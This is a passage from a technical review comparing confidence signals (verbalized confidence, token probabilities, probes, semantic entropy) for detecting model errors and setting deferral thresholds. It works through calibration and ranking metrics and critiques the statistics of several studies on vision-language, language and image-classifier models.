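*Bigger or Cheaper?* examines which model version to run on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Quantization saves memory by storing the model's weights with fewer bits, here 4 instead of 16.

| | 2B, full precision | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.935 |
| Replies with a readable confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, verbalized | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
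| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AURC, token probabilities | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

Token probabilities beat verbalized confidence in every column. Verbalized confidence was weak for the larger model as well as the smallest. The larger model always produced a confidence score, but the score's AUROC was 0.60 or lower in 8 of the 19 conditions. When the system ranked predictions by token probability instead, the most confident 80% contained almost no errors.

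The differences between columns are harder to interpret because the three versions make different mistakes. Ferdous concludes that quantization lowers the 2B model's accuracy only a little but removes much of its confidence signal, with the AUROC falling from 0.95 to 0.80. Part of that drop may come from the format of the replies. The quantized model often replied with just the name of the dish instead of using the two-line format. For those replies, the signal averages over the whole reply, including the first token, whose probability also depends on how likely the model was to begin with "Answer:" instead. A reply can therefore get a low confidence because the model was likely to use the other format, even if it would almost always have named the same dish. Computing the AUROC separately for replies that followed the format would show how much this matters.

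The missing numbers also weaken the comparison within the 4-bit 2B column. Only 64% of replies have a verbalized signal, so its AUROC cannot cover the same predictions as the token signal's unless someone fills in the missing values.

Ferdous recommends the 7B model at 4 bits over the 2B model at full precision. The 7B model has the highest accuracy and the lowest AURC of the three, so the advice is sound for these photographs. The experiment did not include a 7B model at full precision, so it does not show how much quantization hurts performance at that size.

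### How many errors are behind an AUROC

*Small Vision-Language Models* reports the AUROC separately for each condition, and many of those values depend on one or two errors. For example, a model with 99% accuracy on 100 images makes one error. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Wrong answers, out of about 100 | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
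| Unaltered | 1 | 0.49 (0.47–0.51) | 0.92 (0.86–0.97) |
| Mild JPEG compression | 1 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) |
| Mild low light | 1 | 0.39 (0.35–0.43) | 0.96 (0.92–0.99) |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 (0.50–0.75) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 (0.43–0.79) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 (0.30–0.70) | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) | 0.91 (0.80–0.98) |
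| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 (0.54–0.80) | 0.62 (0.48–0.75) |

On unaltered images, the 0.92 means the one wrong answer had a lower token probability than about 91 of the 99 correct ones, while the 0.49 means its stated confidence tied with nearly all of theirs. If token probability were uninformative, a single wrong answer would still rank among the lowest nine of 100 about 9% of the time.

The intervals look much tighter than that because the bootstrap never varies the error's confidence. It draws 100 predictions at random from the original 100, with repeats, and recomputes the AUROC, here 2,000 times. The one error may appear in a draw once, several times or not at all, but it always has the same confidence. (In about 37% of draws it is absent, and the AUROC is undefined.) The interval therefore reflects only variation among the correct answers, not the chance that another error would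 have had a different confidence. Treating 0.92 as a proportion of 99 correct answers gives 0.87 to 0.97, almost exactly the reported interval.

Ferdous calls the difference between the signals "statistically robust" in four conditions where the intervals do not overlap: unaltered images, mild low light, mild loss of resolution and severe rotation. Accuracy is 0.99 in all four, so each comparison rests on about one error. Mild JPEG compression also produced about one error, and the verbalized AUROC there was 1.00. Ferdous rightly warns against drawing conclusions from it, and the same warning applies to the four conditions. They also may not be independent evidence, since every condition reuses the same photographs and one difficult dish could be the error in several of them.

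The same table contains better evidence. The intervals also do not overlap under severe motion blur, medium low light and severe loss of resolution, with seven or eight errors in each condition. These are still few errors, but the three conditions agree and the difference is large. The right way to compare two signals on the same predictions is to compute an interval for the difference in AUROC, using the same draws for both. Two of the studies discussed below do this.

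Under severe low light, the verbalized signal instead has the higher AUROC, though the intervals overlap widely. This condition accounts for 78 of the roughly 143 errors across all 19 conditions. The preprint's abstract gives the token signal's AUROC range as 0.92 to 0.99, which leaves out severe low light and the three glare conditions, where the values are 0.82, 0.85 and 0.91.

Another problem with the severe low-light result is that it differs between two preprints. *Small Vision-Language Models* reports an accuracy of 0.22 in that condition for Qwen2-VL-2B at full precision, while *Bigger or Cheaper?* reports 0.60 for the same model with the same darkening. In the other conditions, average accuracy is higher in the first preprint, at about 0.96 compared with 0.92 in the second. Neither preprint explains the mismatch.

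The two preprints describe scoring differently. *Bigger or Cheaper?* counts a bare dish name as correct if it matches, whereas *Small Vision-Language Models* describes extracting the answer from a line that begins with "Answer:" and mentions no rule for bare names. If the model replied the same way both times, this difference could explain only part of the gap. At most 28 of the full-precision model's 1,900 replies in *Bigger or Cheaper?* lacked a readable confidence, but severe low light alone has 38 more correct answers there than in *Small Vision-Language Models*. Neither figure for severe low light is safe to use until someone reconciles the two sets of results.

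### Recalibrating a nearly constant signal

*Small Vision-Language Models* also tests whether temperature scaling can correct the calibration of the verbalized signal. Ferdous fitted one temperature, 0.50, on separate unaltered images and applied it to every condition. Dividing the log-odds by 0.50 raises a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.988, which is close to the model's 99% accuracy on unaltered images. The ECE on those images fell from 0.090 to 0.002, but in severe low light it rose from 0.650 to 0.756. It also rose under severe glare, severe motion blur, severe loss of resolution and medium low light.

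The ECE got worse where it did because rescaling raised the confidence from 0.90 to 0.988, which moves it away from the accuracy whenever the accuracy is below the midpoint, 0.944. All five conditions that got worse are below that midpoint, and medium glare is the only condition below it that improved, though slightly. Ferdous argues instead that rescaling a nearly constant signal cannot add information it never had. That is true of the ranking, which a strictly increasing function does not change, but it does not explain the worse ECE. A temperature fitted on dark images could have reduced the ECE there by lowering the stated confidence towards 0.5. It could not have brought the ECE near zero, because the accuracy was 0.22 and temperature scaling never moves a confidence from above 0.5 to below it.

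### A larger test of the same contrast

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from March 2026, includes far more errors. Its four models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. GPT-4o got 363 wrong and Gemma 3 27B got 449 wrong. In a separate step, each model saw its own answer again and rated its confidence on the ten-phrase scale described earlier. The token-probability confidence is the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. The experiment used another 1,000 questions to fit both the temperature and an isotonic regression of the verbalized ratings.

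| Model | ECE, verbalized, raw | ECE, verbalized, after isotonic regression | ECE, token probabilities, after temperature scaling | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

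Isotonic regression cut the ECE of the verbalized signal from 0.16–0.27 to 0.032 or less. (The text gives the new range as 0.005–0.032, but the table lists 0.001 for GPT-4o.) The verbalized signal then had lower ECE than the token signal in all four models, but also lower AUROC. The smallest AUROC gap was about 0.10, for Gemma, and the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is only about 0.02 with that many errors.

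The formula for calibrated signals from the second section shows how little the recalibrated ratings differ between answers. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.637. If its recalibrated signal is perfectly calibrated with an AUROC of 0.546, two randomly chosen answers differ in confidence by only 4 percentage points on average. For a calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.746, the difference would be 23 points. Isotonic regression achieved its very low ECE mainly by moving almost every rating close to the model's overall accuracy.

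The main text gives an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token probabilities, and the supplement elsewhere gives 0.81 for Gemma's and 0.89 for Qwen's, all well above the values in the table. These higher values appear alongside the calibration results, which come from separate questions, but the differences are too large to be explained by chance between two sets of 1,000 questions. The table is the safer source because it evaluates both signals on the same answers. Token probabilities rank answers better than stated confidence does with either set of numbers.

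A third signal for Gemma, a probe trained on the model's internal activations just before the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness, slightly below the token signal's 0.62 in that analysis. The probes in *Future Confidence Distillation* beat verbalized confidence, so a probe may be worth training when stated confidence is the only alternative. The Gemma result gives no reason to train one when token probabilities are available.

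### The text before the answer

A model assigns a probability to each token given all the text before it, so the token-probability confidence of the same answer changes with the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured how much this matters, using short answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets, which makes 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. The experiment kept the answers, correctness labels and verbalized confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when reading off the token probabilities.

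One version was the bare question, and another was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it is correct.

| Signal | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probabilities after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probabilities after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The token-probability signal had a higher AUROC after the original prompt than after the other version in all 20 settings. In 8 of them, verbalized confidence ranked predictions better than token probabilities with one prompt version and worse with the other, and the 95% intervals supported the change.

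The average ECE of the token signal hardly changed, although token confidence rose sharply. After the bare question, the average confidence was 0.149, and it was too low in 18 of the 20 settings. After the original prompt, it was 0.732 and too high in all 20. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so underconfidence and overconfidence of similar size give similar values.

Most of the effect comes from the instruction. When Kim and Kang replaced the plain question with a request for only a short guess, the AUROC gap went from 0.153 in favor of verbalized confidence to 0.019 in favor of token probabilities. Adding the request for a probability widened it to 0.055. This is probably because a chat model normally answers a plain question with a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to starting with a bare name, even when the name is right.

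This may explain some of the disagreement in earlier work. Kim and Kang cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who found verbalized confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, and Ni and colleagues (2024), who found token probabilities better on less common questions. For deferral, a system that scores its own answers should use the token probabilities from the prompt that produced those answers, and the deployer should fit the threshold under the same prompt.

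The rule for marking answers also affects the comparison, and it affects ECE more than AUROC. On the 15 settings where requiring an exact match makes sense, using that rule instead of accepting answers that contain the reference changed the gap between the two signals after the bare question by 0.181 in ECE and 0.033 in AUROC. A stricter rule lowers accuracy, and ECE compares every confidence value with accuracy.

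Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. The models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The reference answer got the higher confidence in 32% of pairs and the wrong answer in 22%, while 46% were ties. AUROC counts a tie as half, so this is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.55. The AUROC of 0.70 for the models' own answers compares answers to different questions, so much of it may come from recognising hard questions, as with the probes discussed earlier. Recognising hard questions would not help a system choose between two answers to the same question.

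### Which alternatives the model could have chosen

Signals also differ in whether they take the rejected options into account. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all permitted labels. For free-text answers, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

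An invented example shows why this changes the ranking. In one case, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.02, with the rest spread over other words. In a second case, it gives "Yes" 0.70 and "No" 0.28. The raw probability of "Yes" ranks the second case higher. Dividing it by the sum of the two probabilities reverses the order, giving the first case a confidence of 0.97 and the second 0.71. The new value depends on the probability of "No", which the raw confidence does not contain, so the division is not a recalibration.

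On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the division raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B from 0.457, which is worse than chance, to 0.788. It made almost no difference for GLM-4 9B. In Xie and colleagues' table, the normalized signal does slightly worse in five of 35 comparisons, with the largest drop from 0.796 to 0.778, although they write that it does better for all models and tasks. A finding that "token probabilities" ranked badly may therefore depend on which version the study used.

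### Good ranking with poor calibration

In the Qwen2-VL example, a well-calibrated signal ranks predictions badly. It is at least as common for token probabilities to rank predictions well but be poorly calibrated. Plaut and colleagues reported this pattern in a 2024 paper that *Causal Evidence* cites, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*. The models of that time are out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern. On trivia questions, Xie and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.829 and an ECE of 0.255 for Qwen3 4B, and an AUROC of 0.775 and an ECE of 0.411 for Gemma 3 4B.

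They blame training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and concentrates probability on them, without any pressure to match how often those answers are right. To test this, they trained Qwen3 4B further in three ways on the same material. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce correct answers. The others were GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The averages over seven tasks were:

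| Version of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

These are different models with different mistakes, so the design no longer isolates the signal. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the DPO model's ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047 while its AUROC worsened from 0.773 to 0.629. A developer who tracked only ECE during training would have missed the decline in AUROC. Xie and colleagues explain that ECE fell because accuracy rose, bringing it closer to the model's already very high confidence.

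Supervised fine-tuning improved both metrics, which recalibration alone would not do. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included practice at judging answers, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

Xie and colleagues then used the model's confidence to decide when to look up documents before answering a trivia question. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 increased the share of questions with a lookup from only 25.0% to 30.6% with the released model, but from 1.6% to 83.5% with the fine-tuned one. Xie and colleagues credit better calibration for the finer control, which is right for someone who sets thresholds by hand on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who fits the threshold to a limit on lookups would care about accuracy at similar lookup rates, where the two models are close. The released model gained 7.9 percentage points of accuracy with lookups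 on 21.5% of questions, and the fine-tuned one gained 8.3 points with lookups on 19.4%. The fine-tuned model also ranked its answers better on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.908 instead of 0.829, so calibration need not be the cause of even that small advantage.

### More signals, and models that hide their probabilities

Most of these experiments compare two signals, but *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 on the same responses. The signals include token probabilities, agreement among samples, internal activations and the model's judgement of its own answer. The four tasks cover answers from supplied documents, short factual answers, long factual texts and questions about things that do not exist.

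One of the datasets contains responses that people had already checked for hallucinations, but no token probabilities. Generating new responses would have made the human labels useless, so Agnimo and colleagues fed the old responses back through the models that wrote them and recorded the probability of each token. This method kept the comparison on identical text but limited it to three small models from the Llama 2 and early Mistral families, which are far behind current ones. The ranking of the signals changed substantially from one task or model to another, although several poor signals stayed near the bottom. In some settings, uncertainty was only weakly related to hallucination whichever signal they used. They recommend testing signals under the conditions of the intended use, and Kim and Kang's results are a strong reason to test with the exact prompt wording as well.

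Outsiders cannot run the comparison on many commercial models because they cannot get the token probabilities. For this reason, Ferdous's closest predecessor, a 2025 study in which Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on corrupted images, used only verbalized confidence. Xie and colleagues list the same restriction as a limit of their method, and Kim and Kang leave closed models untested. GPT-4o in *Causal Evidence* is an exception, since OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities. Probabilities can also be hard to get from open models when a hosting company runs them. For DeepSeek, the researchers had to add randomness to the generation because the most deterministic setting did not let them extract the probabilities.

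None of these experiments includes a current frontier model, so they leave open whether token probabilities still have an advantage in such models. Verbalized confidence may have improved, since its AUROC for Claude Opus 4.6 in Cacioli's atlas is 0.806, well above the 0.53 to 0.60 in *Causal Evidence*, though the questions differ. If the provider withholds token probabilities, only the provider can test whether they rank the same answers better than verbalized confidence does. A deployer can still compare verbalized confidence with agreement among samples, because both can be obtained from the model's text alone.

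## Benchmarks across models and changed conditions

Benchmarks score many signals, models or datasets in the same way to test whether the best signal for one model is also best for other models, other data or worse conditions. The largest benchmarks cover image classifiers, and their papers use the terms "failure detection" or "failure prediction" for error detection. Most date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are out of date, but they are still the broadest evidence on how calibration and ranking relate.

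### Signals compared across datasets

Four research fields had developed signals for catching a classifier's mistakes, each with its own tests. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared signals from all four. They used ordinary test images, images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, images of unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and images of classes absent from training. The maximum class probability, the simplest signal, did best overall.

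Some competing confidence signals came from out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate how this differs from error detection with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and is given an image of a breed of ape absent from its training images. If it answers "ape", the answer is correct and a deferral system should keep it. However, a signal would score better on a test of out-of-distribution detection if it flagged the image. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) confirmed on ImageNet that popular out-of-distribution detection methods generally make error detection worse.

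Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC as their main metric because some signals require training the classifier differently, which changes its mistakes. AURC counts those mistakes as well as the ranking. (Bungert, one of the team, later worked with Traub on the objection to AURC and on its replacement, AUGRC.)

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine signals on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and breast ultrasound scans. None of the more advanced signals consistently beat the softmax baseline. The retina test set has 42,670 images, but the ultrasound test set has only about 156, too few to separate signals of similar quality.

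They also simulated two models with the same predictions and the same error-detection AUROC, 0.82, whose ECEs were 0.02 and 0.45.

### Calibration methods that worsen the ranking

A simulation shows only that the two metrics can disagree. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, looked at what happens when researchers actually try to improve calibration. They trained image classifiers with several methods known to lower ECE and compared them with ordinary training. Two of the methods gave these results for ResNet110, a 110-layer network, on CIFAR-10:

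| Training method | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Share of errors accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.041 | 0.908 | 0.0099 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 0.030 | 0.869 | 0.0151 | 41.2% |
| Focal loss | 0.016 | 0.907 | 0.0107 | 45.9% |

Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, improved the ECE and clearly worsened the AUROC. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, improved the ECE much more and left the AUROC almost unchanged. So the size of the calibration gain does not predict the damage to the ranking.

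Each training method produces a different network with different mistakes, which makes the AUROC values hard to compare. The difference between the published AURC and excess AURC depends only on the error rate, which works out to about 6.3% for ordinary training and 5.8% for mixup. The mixup network therefore made fewer mistakes but still had the worse AURC, so harder-to-spot mistakes don't fully explain its lower AUROC.

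In the last column of the table, however, mixup does better. At that threshold, both networks answer about 92% of the images, and the values imply a selective risk of 3.1% with ordinary training and 2.6% with mixup. Mixup would be the better choice for a deployer who plans to defer 8% of inputs. Each value in this column comes from three training runs that varied by about 2.5 percentage points, so the advantage is uncertain for this network alone. But mixup also accepted a smaller share of errors with the other three networks on CIFAR-10, even though its AUROC was lower with all four. The harm from mixup is concentrated among the most confident predictions, which matter less at high coverage.

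Zhu and colleagues conclude that most calibration methods are "useless or harmful" for failure prediction. Their results are less negative on the harder CIFAR-100, where mixup had a lower AURC than ordinary training on three of the four networks, partly because its accuracy was higher.

Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target slightly below 1 for the right class, caused the largest drop in AUROC. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, it lowered the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819. Label smoothing and mixup both reduced the average confidence in correct predictions, which lowers ECE when a network is overconfident overall. But reducing this confidence also moves correct predictions into the range where the errors are. ECE, as an average over all predictions, can therefore improve while correct and incorrect predictions become harder to separate.

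### 523 ImageNet classifiers

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, using each classifier's maximum class probability as its confidence signal.

They report the rank correlation between AUROC and ECE. Higher AUROC and lower ECE are better, so a negative correlation means the two metrics tend to agree.

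| Models | Rank correlation of AUROC and ECE |
|---|---|
| All 523 | −0.44 |
| 33 ResNets | −0.74 |
| 28 XCiTs (a family of image transformers) | +0.76 |

Choosing among the ResNets by ECE would usually give a model that also has a good error-detection AUROC, but choosing among the XCiTs the same way would usually give one of the family's worse AUROCs. The moderate agreement between the two metrics across all 523 models therefore doesn't predict how well they agree within one family, which matters because a developer picking a model size is often choosing within a family.

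Model size did not have a consistent effect either. Guo and colleagues had found that larger networks were less well calibrated, but across these models the correlation between ECE and size was close to zero. Some individual families had strong correlations with size, but the direction varied. As DLA models grew, their ECE got worse and their AUROC improved, while XCiT models showed the opposite pattern.

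Certain vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) had the best AUROC and the best ECE, and one of them reached 99% selective accuracy at 47% coverage. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate the outputs of another, improved both metrics more than any other training technique compared. These results balance those of Zhu and colleagues by showing that calibration can improve without making the ranking worse.

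A model with a low AURC can still miss a strict accuracy target. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, had higher accuracy and a lower AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller vision transformer. But EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage, while the transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. A deployer with a 5% error limit who chose between them by AURC would have picked the model that could not meet the limit. Galil and colleagues recommend measuring coverage at the required accuracy whenever that requirement is known.

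Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC, in some cases by a lot, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that it slightly worsened error detection and that even a temperature chosen on the test set barely improved it. The fitted temperatures probably explain the difference. In Galil and colleagues' results, the models that gained tended to have a temperature below 1, which raises confidence, and those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Zhu and colleagues studied overconfident networks, which need a temperature above 1.

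Bernhardt and colleagues say that temperature scaling has no effect on failure detection, but this is strictly true only for their two-class tasks. With more classes, the effect can still be small, as in Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 experiment on CIFAR-100.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks have not settled which signal is best, and some of their main results are for other tasks. *VOLTA* compares its own method with ten established ones. It reports an ECE of 0.010 and an AUROC of 0.802 for its method, while the others have ECEs of 0.044 to 0.102. That AUROC measures how well the method recognises images from outside the training data, so it does not show how well the confidence separates correct predictions from mistakes on familiar images.

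Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 medical conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. They use another kind of AUROC, the "selective AUROC", which is the ordinary AUROC for telling patients with a condition from those without it, computed on the cases the system answers and averaged over coverage. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764 but worsened the ECE from 2.1% to 4.9%. Temperature scaling improved the ECE slightly, from 2.1% to 2.0%, and left the selective AUROC at 0.705.

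Lechuga López and colleagues found that withholding uncertain predictions often lowered the AUROC on the rest, and interpreted this as a failure of selective prediction. But the AUROC can fall even when the error rate on the remaining predictions also falls. Suppose a model gives 80 patients a 5% probability of a condition and 20 patients a 30% probability. Both probabilities are exactly right, so 4 patients in the first group and 6 in the second have the condition. The model predicts "absent" for everyone and is wrong for 10 of the 100. If it defers the 20 less certain cases, its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the ordinary AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.50 because the remaining patients all have the same score. The four patients it still misses are a serious concern, and Lechuga López and colleagues are right to examine each condition separately.

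*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests whether combining more signals helps predict errors. All its experiments use ordinary CIFAR-10 images and one training run of one network, so they don't test distribution shift (changes in the data), despite the name. The first combination uses the maximum class probability and the entropy, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are. The second adds the distance between the network's internal representation of an image and the average representation for the predicted class. A logistic regression turns each combination into a probability of error.

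| | Two signals | Two signals and distance |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of the error probability | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| AUROC | 0.924 | 0.881 |
| Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions | 8 | 34 |
| Errors among the 9,000 most trusted predictions | 282 | 286 |
| Coverage with a 5% risk limit and 1,000 labelled images | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| Coverage with a 5% risk limit and 250 labelled images | 70.8% | 0% |

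Adding the distance improved the ECE but made the ranking worse. Both combinations use the same 10,000 predictions, including the same 708 errors, so different mistakes cannot explain the result. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for the loss in AUROC. Gogulapati puts little weight on the small difference in ECE because many of the bins hold few predictions. Like mixup, the distance worsened the ranking among the most confident predictions and made almost no difference at 90% coverage.

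The difference in the last row looks larger than it should. Thresholds had to pass an upper bound on the risk, which was strict because it covered 315 combinations of signal, threshold and sample size. To pass at a 5% limit, a threshold had to accept at least 171 predictions, or 68% of a sample of 250, even if none were errors. At 70% coverage, the test error rate was 0.61% with two signals and 1.59% with the distance added. At those rates, 175 accepted predictions would contain no errors about 34% of the time with two signals and 6% with the distance added. Two signals were more likely to pass, but they would probably also have failed on a different sample of 250 images.

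### Carrying a threshold over to new conditions

Jaeger and colleagues tested changed conditions, but AURC averages over all thresholds within each condition. Their scores therefore do not show how well a system performs if it keeps its old threshold when the inputs change. Many deployed systems keep the old threshold because their operators have no labelled data from the new conditions or do not notice the change.

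Ferdous tested whether thresholds transfer, using the food photographs from the previous section. For each of two versions of Qwen2-VL, he set a threshold on token-probability confidence so that the model answered 90% of the unaltered images. He then applied the same threshold to the degraded images.

| Model | Condition | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong answers, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
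| 2B, 4-bit | Unaltered | 0.90 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 2B, 4-bit | Severe low light | 0.48 | 0.88 | 6% |
| 2B, 4-bit | Severe glare | 0.65 | 0.82 | 12% |
| 7B, 4-bit | Unaltered | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 7B, 4-bit | Severe low light | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 7B, 4-bit | Severe glare | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0% |

The threshold rejected every wrong answer from the larger model in all conditions. For the smaller model, selective risk rose from 2% to 18% under severe glare. Average AUROC was 0.98 for the larger model and 0.80 for the smaller, and Ferdous calls the difference in selective risk "a direct consequence" of that gap.

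AUROC alone cannot guarantee this. If every confidence value in a condition rises by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but wrong answers that used to be below the threshold may now be above it. Here is an invented model with a threshold of 0.75, fitted to answer 90% of ten clear images:

| Condition | Confidence of correct answers | Confidence of wrong answers | AUROC | Answered | Wrong among those answered |
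|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.75 (9 answers) | 0.60 (1 answer) | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Dark images, same levels | 0.75 (6 answers) | 0.60 (4 answers) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Dark images, all 0.20 higher | 0.95 (6 answers) | 0.80 (4 answers) | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Dark images, all 0.20 lower | 0.55 (6 answers) | 0.40 (4 answers) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking is perfect in every row, but in the third row the system answers everything and gets 40% wrong, and in the fourth it avoids mistakes only by answering nothing. A high AUROC isn't necessary for safety either. If a model gave every dark image a confidence of 0.50, the AUROC would be 0.5, but the threshold would still keep out every error.

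Pooling predictions across conditions can reveal this problem, but averaging the AUROC over conditions, as Ferdous does, cannot. When the clear images are pooled with the dark ones whose confidence was raised, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.52, because the wrong answers on dark images have higher confidence than the correct answers on clear ones.

Ferdous's explanation is still partly right, because good separation protects against another kind of change. Let $r$ be the error rate, $q_w$ the share of wrong predictions above the threshold and $q_c$ the share of correct ones. Then

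$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{r\,q_w}{r\,q_w + (1-r)\,q_c}.$$

Suppose the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions and 30% of wrong ones. With an error rate of 5%, selective risk is 1.6%. If harder images raise the error rate to 40% but the confidence distributions for correct and wrong predictions stay the same, selective risk rises to 17% and coverage falls from 92% to 69%, even though the AUROC is unchanged. If the threshold accepted no wrong predictions ($q_w = 0$), selective risk would stay at zero whatever the error rate.

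A threshold therefore transfers safely when very few wrong answers score above it in the new condition. This requires good separation around the threshold, which a high AUROC makes more likely, and stable score levels, or at least no rise in the confidence of wrong answers. Stable levels alone are not enough. For example, the confidence Qwen2-VL stated in words hardly changed under any degradation, but it was useless for finding errors.

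The published results do not show how much each of these causes contributed to the smaller model's failure. Refitting its threshold on the glare images would help separate them. The old threshold would be at fault if a stricter one restored 98% selective accuracy at reasonable coverage, and the ranking would be at fault if no threshold did. Testing the 2B model at full precision would also help, since its average AUROC of 0.95 is close to the larger model's. Ferdous's transfer table leaves it out, although he concludes that the larger model is the only one of the three with a trustworthy threshold.

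The larger model's record also rests on few images. It answered only 39 of the 100 photographs in severe low light, all correctly, so its true selective risk there could be as high as 7.4% by the binomial bound used for fitted thresholds. Its accuracy on all 100 was 0.80, so the 61 it deferred included about 41 correct answers along with the 20 wrong ones. Its confidence fell more than necessary, which doesn't raise selective risk but could send a review team more cases than it can handle.

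A deployer can monitor coverage without labels, and a large change is a reason to stop trusting the threshold. However, stable coverage does not prove that most answers are still correct. Falling coverage also does not mean that the system is abstaining often enough. The smaller model answered fewer images under glare than on unaltered ones, yet six times as many of its answers were wrong.

### The gap between target and achieved risk

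Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, propose a metric for whether a fitted threshold delivers the risk the deployer asked for. For each target risk $\alpha$, they choose the most permissive threshold with an observed error rate of at most $\alpha$ on the fitting data. They then measure the selective risk $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ on other questions. The target calibration error (TCE) is the average gap,

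$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\bigl|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha\bigr|,$$

with targets from 5% to 30%.

Unlike ECE, TCE compares a target with the achieved result and uses confidence only to decide which questions the system answers. Recalibrating signal B from the earlier examples reduces its ECE from 0.24 to 0 but would not change its TCE, because the refitted threshold would select the same predictions. TCE also depends on the rule for choosing the threshold and the amount of data used to fit it, neither of which affects the ECE of a fixed signal.

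Phillips and colleagues used TCE to compare signals for four small language models on general and medical questions. One signal was semantic entropy, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree. Another combined semantic entropy with a correctness probe.

| Model and questions | Signal | AUROC | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, trivia | Semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.045 |
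| Qwen3 4B, trivia | Combined with a probe | 0.910 | 0.077 |
| Ministral 8B, biomedical | Semantic entropy | 0.811 | 0.071 |
| Ministral 8B, biomedical | Combined with a probe | 0.791 | 0.061 |

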